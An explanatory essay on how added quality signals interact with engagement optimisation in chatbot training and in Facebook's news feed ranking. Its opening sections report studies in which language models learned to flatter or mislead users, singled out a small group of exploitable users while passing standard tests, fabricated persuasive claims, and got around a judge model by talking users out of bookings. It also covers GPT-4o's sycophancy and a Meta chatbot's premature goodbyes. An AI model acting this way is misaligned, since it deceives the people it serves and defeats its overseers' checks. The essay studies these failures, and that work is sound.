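The evidence from chatbots is more direct, though most of it comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered personal support, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. In each setting, they designed the feedback so that misleading or flattering the user could earn a better rating than an honest answer. The model learned to mislead or flatter users within a few rounds of training.

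The researchers then changed the support conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their background and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. This finding may apply to feeds better than the others do, because a feed also has each person's history and selects items for each person. An average quality score could stay high while a small group got much worse posts.

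In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. Two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners and on the audience's reasons. The table shows the percentage of messages that another model flagged for harmful content before and after training.

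| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

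Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular with the simulated audience, so becoming more popular doesn't always require less accuracy.

The gains in appeal carried over to people in one check, where participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the training reward included nothing for truthfulness, so truth was an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. The study therefore tests only part of the argument about added signals, and doesn't show what would have happened if the reward had given truthfulness some weight.

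### Adding a counterweight

Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. Harmful behavior fell only a little, yet the models did better on safety tests. The safety examples probably covered different situations from the ones in which users rewarded harm, so a model could learn both behaviors without much conflict.

Another language model also acted as a judge, removing harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking conversations, the model trained without the judge learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding the judge stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was less likely to catch. This is the clearest published example of a trained system getting around an added safeguard. Because it comes from simulated users in a setting built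 to reward deception, it shows that the effect is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty inside the reward. Language models played prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a simulated juror and was supposed to use only the evidence provided. When the reward depended almost entirely on the change in the juror's belief, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six with a skeptical juror.

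Telling the models which tactics were acceptable and training them first on clean examples reduced the problem at the start, but the benefit shrank as training on persuasion continued. The penalty, which subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each improper tactic that a judge model found, worked better. A skeptical juror started with a belief of 0.1, so the largest possible gain was 0.9, and three improper tactics canceled it. Improper tactics fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one.

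The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. With it, the juror's change in belief improved by about a quarter during training, compared with about three quarters for the smaller model without it. Adding clean examples from a stronger model gave a better balance. Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, while false and distorted claims were harder to remove.

Wei and colleagues used the same judge model to apply the penalty and to measure the result, so the prosecutor would have produced the same figures whether it had stopped fabricating or had learned to write fabrications the judge misses. Ratings from a separate judge would help tell the two apart. Teaching the models to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at spotting them, but they used about as many improper tactics as before.

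### When user feedback was the added signal

Companies have also done the reverse, adding user feedback to systems trained mainly for quality. One such update, made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

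OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unknown how much the ratings reward contributed on its own.

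Before launch, offline evaluations looked good and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation measured flattery, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The company has since added such evaluations and said it would block launches over behavior problems even when live tests look good.

In this case, one signal outweighed another. It is unclear whether the system learned to get around a signal, because nobody has shown that the main reward's measured value stayed high. The case does show that the quality a company cares about can fall while everything it measures looks fine.

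Meta tested a similar mixture at different weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot. They kept the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varied only the weight on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
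|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes repeatedly. Han and colleagues saw obvious cases of this only at the higher weight. But the lower weight produced about a third of the higher weight's gain in hearts and more than half of its rise in goodbyes, and both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A small weight therefore didn't prevent the model from exploiting the added signal.

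Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that predicted hearts count only when a reply is very helpful. That should allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation and discourage one in the middle, provided the one in the middle gets a lower helpfulness score.

A later Meta project limited the role of user feedback instead. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the company's social chatbots, reports that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct training targets. One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After an experiment failed, the team used these models only to provide additional scores when ranking several sampled replies.

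## How content producers and companies undo the added signal

An added signal can also lose its effect without the ranking model learning anything. Producers can change their posts to suit the new score, and the company can weaken the signal, or refuse to strengthen it, to keep engagement from falling. Most of the evidence of both comes from Facebook, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed many of its internal documents in 2021.

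### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and they wrote fewer original posts. In January 2018, the company announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. Zuckerberg said passive viewing was bad for people and predicted people would spend less time on Facebook. Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed show that the company also feared users might eventually leave.

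The team had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same set of documents. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of response. These were the launch weights:

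| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least about five different words. It could multiply the comment's points by a factor for the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore still worth 9 points.

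MSI counts user actions, so it is an engagement signal, not a values-based one. But Facebook based the weights partly on what people said they valued, and producers can respond to any new score as they did to MSI.

In the surveys, people said that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction, and many put a low value on reshares of their posts. But the surveys left a large gap. Jenna Burrell, of the research organization Data & Society, told CNN that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. An insult could earn as many points as a condolence message of the same length.

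MSI slowed the fall in comments, and in most tests it raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell according to Hagey and Horwitz, but rose according to a 2019 research note that Metz cites. Users found content from close friends more trustworthy and meaningful. Yet when Facebook surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had become worse.

That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about the posts that were doing best. A list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about self-care or animals had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

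BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in its own analysis that November, Facebook found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. It found the same problem at other popular publishers.

Political parties described a similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its tone. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed clashes over Catalan independence, so the rise is weak evidence of MSI's effect.

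A feed can become more divisive because the ranker picks different posts or because producers write different ones. Facebook tested MSI on subsets of users three times before launching it. Those tests could measure changes in which posts the ranker picked but, like most small tests, gave publishers little reason to write different posts.

Some people found easier ways to raise the score. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that until the autumn of 2020, a comment containing only a period counted as much as 15 likes. Ignoring the relationship factors, a page that persuaded 100 followers to type a period gained as much as from 1,500 likes. Facebook stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes that cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

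### Creators who can buy quality or clickbait

A creator who wants more engagement can improve a post or add tricks such as a sensational headline. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this choice as a game. In the model, both raise engagement, but clickbait takes less effort and makes the post worse for readers, who skip a post if they would be better off doing something else.

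Their first example becomes very simple with one type of reader and two creators. Let q be a post's quality and b its clickbait. Then

reader's benefit = q − b

engagement = q + b

creator's cost = q + γb

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the price of a unit of clickbait. The platform shows the post with more engagement, provided that the reader's benefit isn't negative. Being shown is worth 1 to the creator.

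Clickbait gains engagement with less effort than quality does, so each creator adds as much of it as the reader will tolerate, which means b = q. The post then takes (1 + γ)q of effort, and the creator who invests more in quality wins. Neither creator can settle on a fixed q, because the other would invest slightly more. In equilibrium, both pick q uniformly at random between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). A creator who picks q wins with probability (1 + γ)q, which equals the effort, so every choice in the range is equally good.

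The better of two such random picks averages two thirds of the maximum, so the reader sees an average quality of

2 / (3(1 + γ))

If the platform ranks by quality alone, creators gain nothing from clickbait. They then choose a quality q between 0 and 1, and the reader sees an average quality of 2/3.

| Ranking | Price of clickbait γ | Quality seen | Clickbait seen | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
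| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

Under engagement ranking, the best posts also have the most clickbait. The paper proves more generally that if all readers are alike and clickbait costs something to produce, a post with more clickbait never has lower quality than a post with less. It also proves the more surprising result in the table's first two rows, that readers get less quality when clickbait becomes more expensive. This happens because winning is worth the same as before, but creators now spend part of that value on clickbait.

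The paper doesn't examine a score that mixes engagement with quality, but the example extends to one. Suppose the platform ranks by q + b + λq. A unit of quality now adds 1 + λ points at a cost of 1, while a unit of clickbait adds 1 point at a cost of γ. Clickbait remains the cheaper source of points as long as

λ < 1/γ − 1

At γ = 0.5, any quality weight below 1 doesn't change the equilibrium. With a weight above 1, creators stop making clickbait, and readers get the same posts as under quality ranking. If clickbait costs creators nothing to make, no weight is large enough to have this effect.

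This is much less encouraging than the result for fixed posts, where even a small λ moves some better posts up. The sudden jump at λ = 1 comes from the example's linear costs. If each extra piece of clickbait cost more than the last, creators would probably change their mix gradually, and a small λ would have a small effect. The example also assumes the platform can measure quality perfectly.

The model's assumption that readers can judge quality and clickbait before reading matters even more. Under that assumption, creators can add clickbait only if they also add quality. But a misleading headline works because readers can't tell it is misleading until they click. If readers can't judge an article in advance, making clickbait easier to produce might lower quality instead of raising it.

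Differences between readers also weaken creators' incentive to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which N types of readers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, and clickbait takes no effort to produce. Each creator in effect competes for one type and has little to gain from quality. The average quality that readers see is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. With enough types, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. A platform that cares only about engagement could therefore have a reason to reward quality, though it would have to estimate quality from scarce user feedback.

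The researchers looked for the predicted link between quality and clickbait in survey data on tweets, using the tweet author's anger to represent clickbait and the number of likes to represent quality. The rank correlation was 0.13 in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support because likes are a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if angry tweets attracted more likes.

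### The launch rule as a hidden floor

A company can also limit a quality signal's effect through its rule for approving changes. If it rejects any change that noticeably reduces sessions, it is in effect maximizing quality subject to a floor on engagement, even if the ranking formula contains no such floor.

Facebook ran into such a limit in its "bad for the world" experiments. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it predicted users would call bad.

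The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved the second version.

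The published account has no figures, so it's unclear how much of the original benefit remained. A broad, weak demotion can be an efficient compromise, because the first small changes to the order lose the least engagement. But the team seems to have changed its approach because sessions fell, without first deciding how many sessions a given reduction in harm was worth.

Facebook denied that usage alone decides such cases. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the New York Times that no change to the feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. Both accounts can be true, since a fall in sessions may block a change even if Facebook also considers other factors.

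Two years after Facebook introduced MSI to improve the feed, a possible fall in MSI had also become a reason not to launch a fix. Facebook's data scientists had found that boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains also spread false content. The company removed the boost for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. When the integrity team proposed removing it more widely, its leader, Anna Stepanov, recorded Zuckerberg's answer in an internal memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

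A launch rule can undo a quality term after the company has adopted it. Suppose a new term raises independent quality ratings by 10 points without reducing sessions. Over the next year, the company launches 20 other changes, each of which raises sessions slightly and lowers quality by half a point, too little for a two-week test to detect. Every change passes, and by the end of the year the gain is gone, even though the quality term is still in the formula with its original weight. This can happen whenever launch tests measure sessions more precisely than quality.

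Companies also reject quality measures for reasons other than lost engagement. Two of the Times's sources said that Facebook limited its demotion of "hate bait" (posts that provoke hateful comments) because a wider version would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this, saying that the measure could punish publishers for their followers' comments and that hostile users could exploit it by flooding a page with toxic comments.

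Investigators for the US House committee on the January 6 attack also came to doubt a purely financial explanation. They write in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that they had expected to find platforms resisting safety measures to protect profits, but found little direct evidence of this for the 2020 election. People inside the companies more often resisted for political reasons, such as not wanting to anger the right.

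### The temporary boost for reliable publishers

Facebook gave each news publisher an internal score for "news ecosystem quality", or NEQ, based on signals about its journalism. The score normally had little influence on the feed. A few days after the 2020 US election, as false claims of voter fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight. Posts from CNN, NPR and the New York Times became more visible, and posts from highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

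According to a draft staff report for the January 6th Committee (2023), Facebook launched the boost on November 7, cut it to 75% of its strength on December 1, 50% on December 3 and 25% on December 8, and ended it on December 10. The company restored it on January 13, a week after the attack on the Capitol, and ended it again on February 16.

Some employees had wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Rosen told reporters that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". When the company confirmed the reversal, Osborne called the boost a temporary change to limit inaccurate claims about the election, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. But Haugen said the company had changed its settings back "to prioritize growth over safety", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

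The dates and internal documents support parts of both accounts. The boost was one of 63 emergency measures, and by early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to their pre-election level. The company also kept some of the measures. The staff report lists no end date for a demotion of civic videos from news pages with low NEQ scores, and Facebook made a weaker version of one hate-speech demotion permanent. But according to the report, many of the emergency measures hurt growth, which caused friction with other teams. None of this shows how the NEQ boost itself affected sessions, and the Times reported at the time that its effect on time spent was unclear.

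Facebook dropped a different quality signal because it had too little effect. In June 2020, it began to boost original reporting and demote news from publishers that didn't name their reporters or editorial staff. Brown and Levin (2020) explained in *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* that publishers without this information often lacked credibility with readers and produced clickbait. In a December 2021 update to the same page, Facebook announced that it had stopped using the authorship signal because it "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem".

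Facebook didn't say why the signal had failed. It may have been too easy to satisfy, since a clickbait site could add a staff page without improving its articles. It may also have affected few publishers, because Facebook used it only in a limited number of markets. The December 2021 update didn't withdraw the boost for original reporting, which is harder to earn with a change like adding a staff page.

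### Measurements from outside Facebook

Outside researchers have found signs that these changes affected what people saw. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used data from Meta on views of news from more than a thousand sources. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021.

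That period includes the five weeks in December and January when the NEQ boost was off, so the boost can't explain the whole drop. Other emergency measures were running, and the news was unusual. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation could have made the drop look larger than it was.

Their finding also complicates a result from the 2020 election experiments, in which people on a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources than the comparison group, which had the emergency version of the feed for part of the experiment. Facebook's ordinary ranking would probably have done worse against the chronological feed.

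A drop in low-quality news doesn't always last. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that low-quality sites received about 20% to 30% of engagement with news links. Their share fell suddenly twice, once after a break in the engagement data around March 2018 and once before another break around March 2020. Around the second break, engagement fell sharply for all low-quality sites and then rebounded quickly, mainly because of one group of them. Some publishers may have adapted, or Facebook may have changed the feed again, but the engagement data alone can't show which.

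The longest record covers Facebook's later decision to show less news and politics. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025. They used reactions as a stand-in for visibility and, for comparison, collected posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of restaurant chains and sports leagues.

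Facebook began testing the reduction in February 2021 and had applied it worldwide by July 2022. Reactions to a typical news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages' posts rose by a similar percentage. News organizations kept posting at about the same rate, so a shortage of news is unlikely to explain the drop.

The reduction applied to reliable and unreliable news alike, so it wasn't a quality term, but it had some of the same effect because readers saw less low-quality news along with less news overall. Low-quality outlets had received the most reactions per post, especially around elections, so they had the most to lose. While visibility was reduced, the differences between low-, medium- and high-quality outlets were no longer statistically significant.

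Meta announced the end of the policy on January 7, 2025. Average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193, but only low- and medium-quality outlets had an increase. If the policy change caused this, four years of reduced visibility provided little lasting protection after the policy ended.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than for the decline. The statistical break falls around December 9, before the announcement, and the data end five weeks after it. Talaga and colleagues note that the contentious start of Donald Trump's second term may explain some of the rise. Reactions are also an imperfect measure of views, since a low-quality post may get more reactions from the same number of readers.

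### Which safeguards address which problem

Facebook's secrecy about its weights did little to stop producers from adapting to MSI, although the company has often justified it by saying that publishing the weights would show bad actors how to exploit the system. BuzzFeed inferred the new incentives from how its own posts performed, and any organization that posts every day can run the same informal experiment. As Merrill and Oremus observe, people who want a large audience will notice which posts do better.

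In Immorlica and colleagues' model, keeping the score secret can even lower quality. Creators have to work out how the score is calculated, so clickbait takes more effort, and they put less effort into quality as a result. The researchers therefore encourage platforms to publish their algorithms. That conclusion depends on readers refusing posts with too much clickbait, so it is a weak basis for policy by itself. X published its ranking weights in August 2026, which offers a chance to see how producers respond, although X also changed the weights.

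Secrecy makes it easier for a company to withdraw a signal unnoticed. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the public doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency measures. They warn that a platform could temporarily improve its feed while researchers are studying it. A company could reduce this risk by announcing when it adds, weakens or removes a major quality term, even if it doesn't publish every weight.

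Frequent re-rating is a more direct answer to producers who adapt. New raters, who don't know the existing scores, judge current posts and publishers. An outlet that earned a high NEQ score and then turned to clickbait would lose its advantage at the next rating. New ratings would also show when a measure such as comment length no longer indicated a good conversation.

Facebook detected problems with MSI early but was slow to fix them. Within months of the launch, its surveys showed that users thought the quality of their feeds had declined, and by the end of 2018 its staff had described the incentives MSI created for publishers. Single-character comments still counted for nearly two more years. Re-rating helps only if somebody has the authority to change the score when the ratings fall, and it has no effect on launch decisions if the launch rule ignores the ratings.

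A published holdout would make the company's decisions easier to check. If Facebook had regularly reported the difference between its normal feed and one without the quality terms, outsiders could have seen that difference shrink when the company weakened a term. Bagchi and colleagues had to infer the effect from a change over time, which they couldn't separate from the events of the election. Such work has become harder because Facebook hasn't updated the dataset they used since 2022. Bagchi and colleagues argue that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could support independent audits if governments enforce them properly.

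A holdout is much less useful for detecting whether producers have adapted. If publishers turn to outrage, both groups may get worse posts, and the difference between them may stay the same. To catch this, the platform would also have to rate a sample of all new posts and compare it with samples from earlier years.

Because the launch rule sets a hidden floor on sessions, a company needs a goal that takes precedence over the launch test. It could decide in advance how large a fall in sessions it would accept for a given gain in independently rated quality. The stronger "bad for the world" demotion might have passed under such a rule, and if it had failed, the company would at least have had to say what the reduction in harm was worth. Checking a yearly quality target against a holdout would also show the total effect of 20 changes that each looked harmless.

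The choice of measure still matters, because Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric was itself a company goal and became a reason to keep a harmful boost. A quality goal would need a measure that producers can't raise as easily as they raised comment counts. A quality goal would also do little about political resistance, because a score that lowers Breitbart's visibility can draw accusations of bias even if it leaves sessions unchanged.
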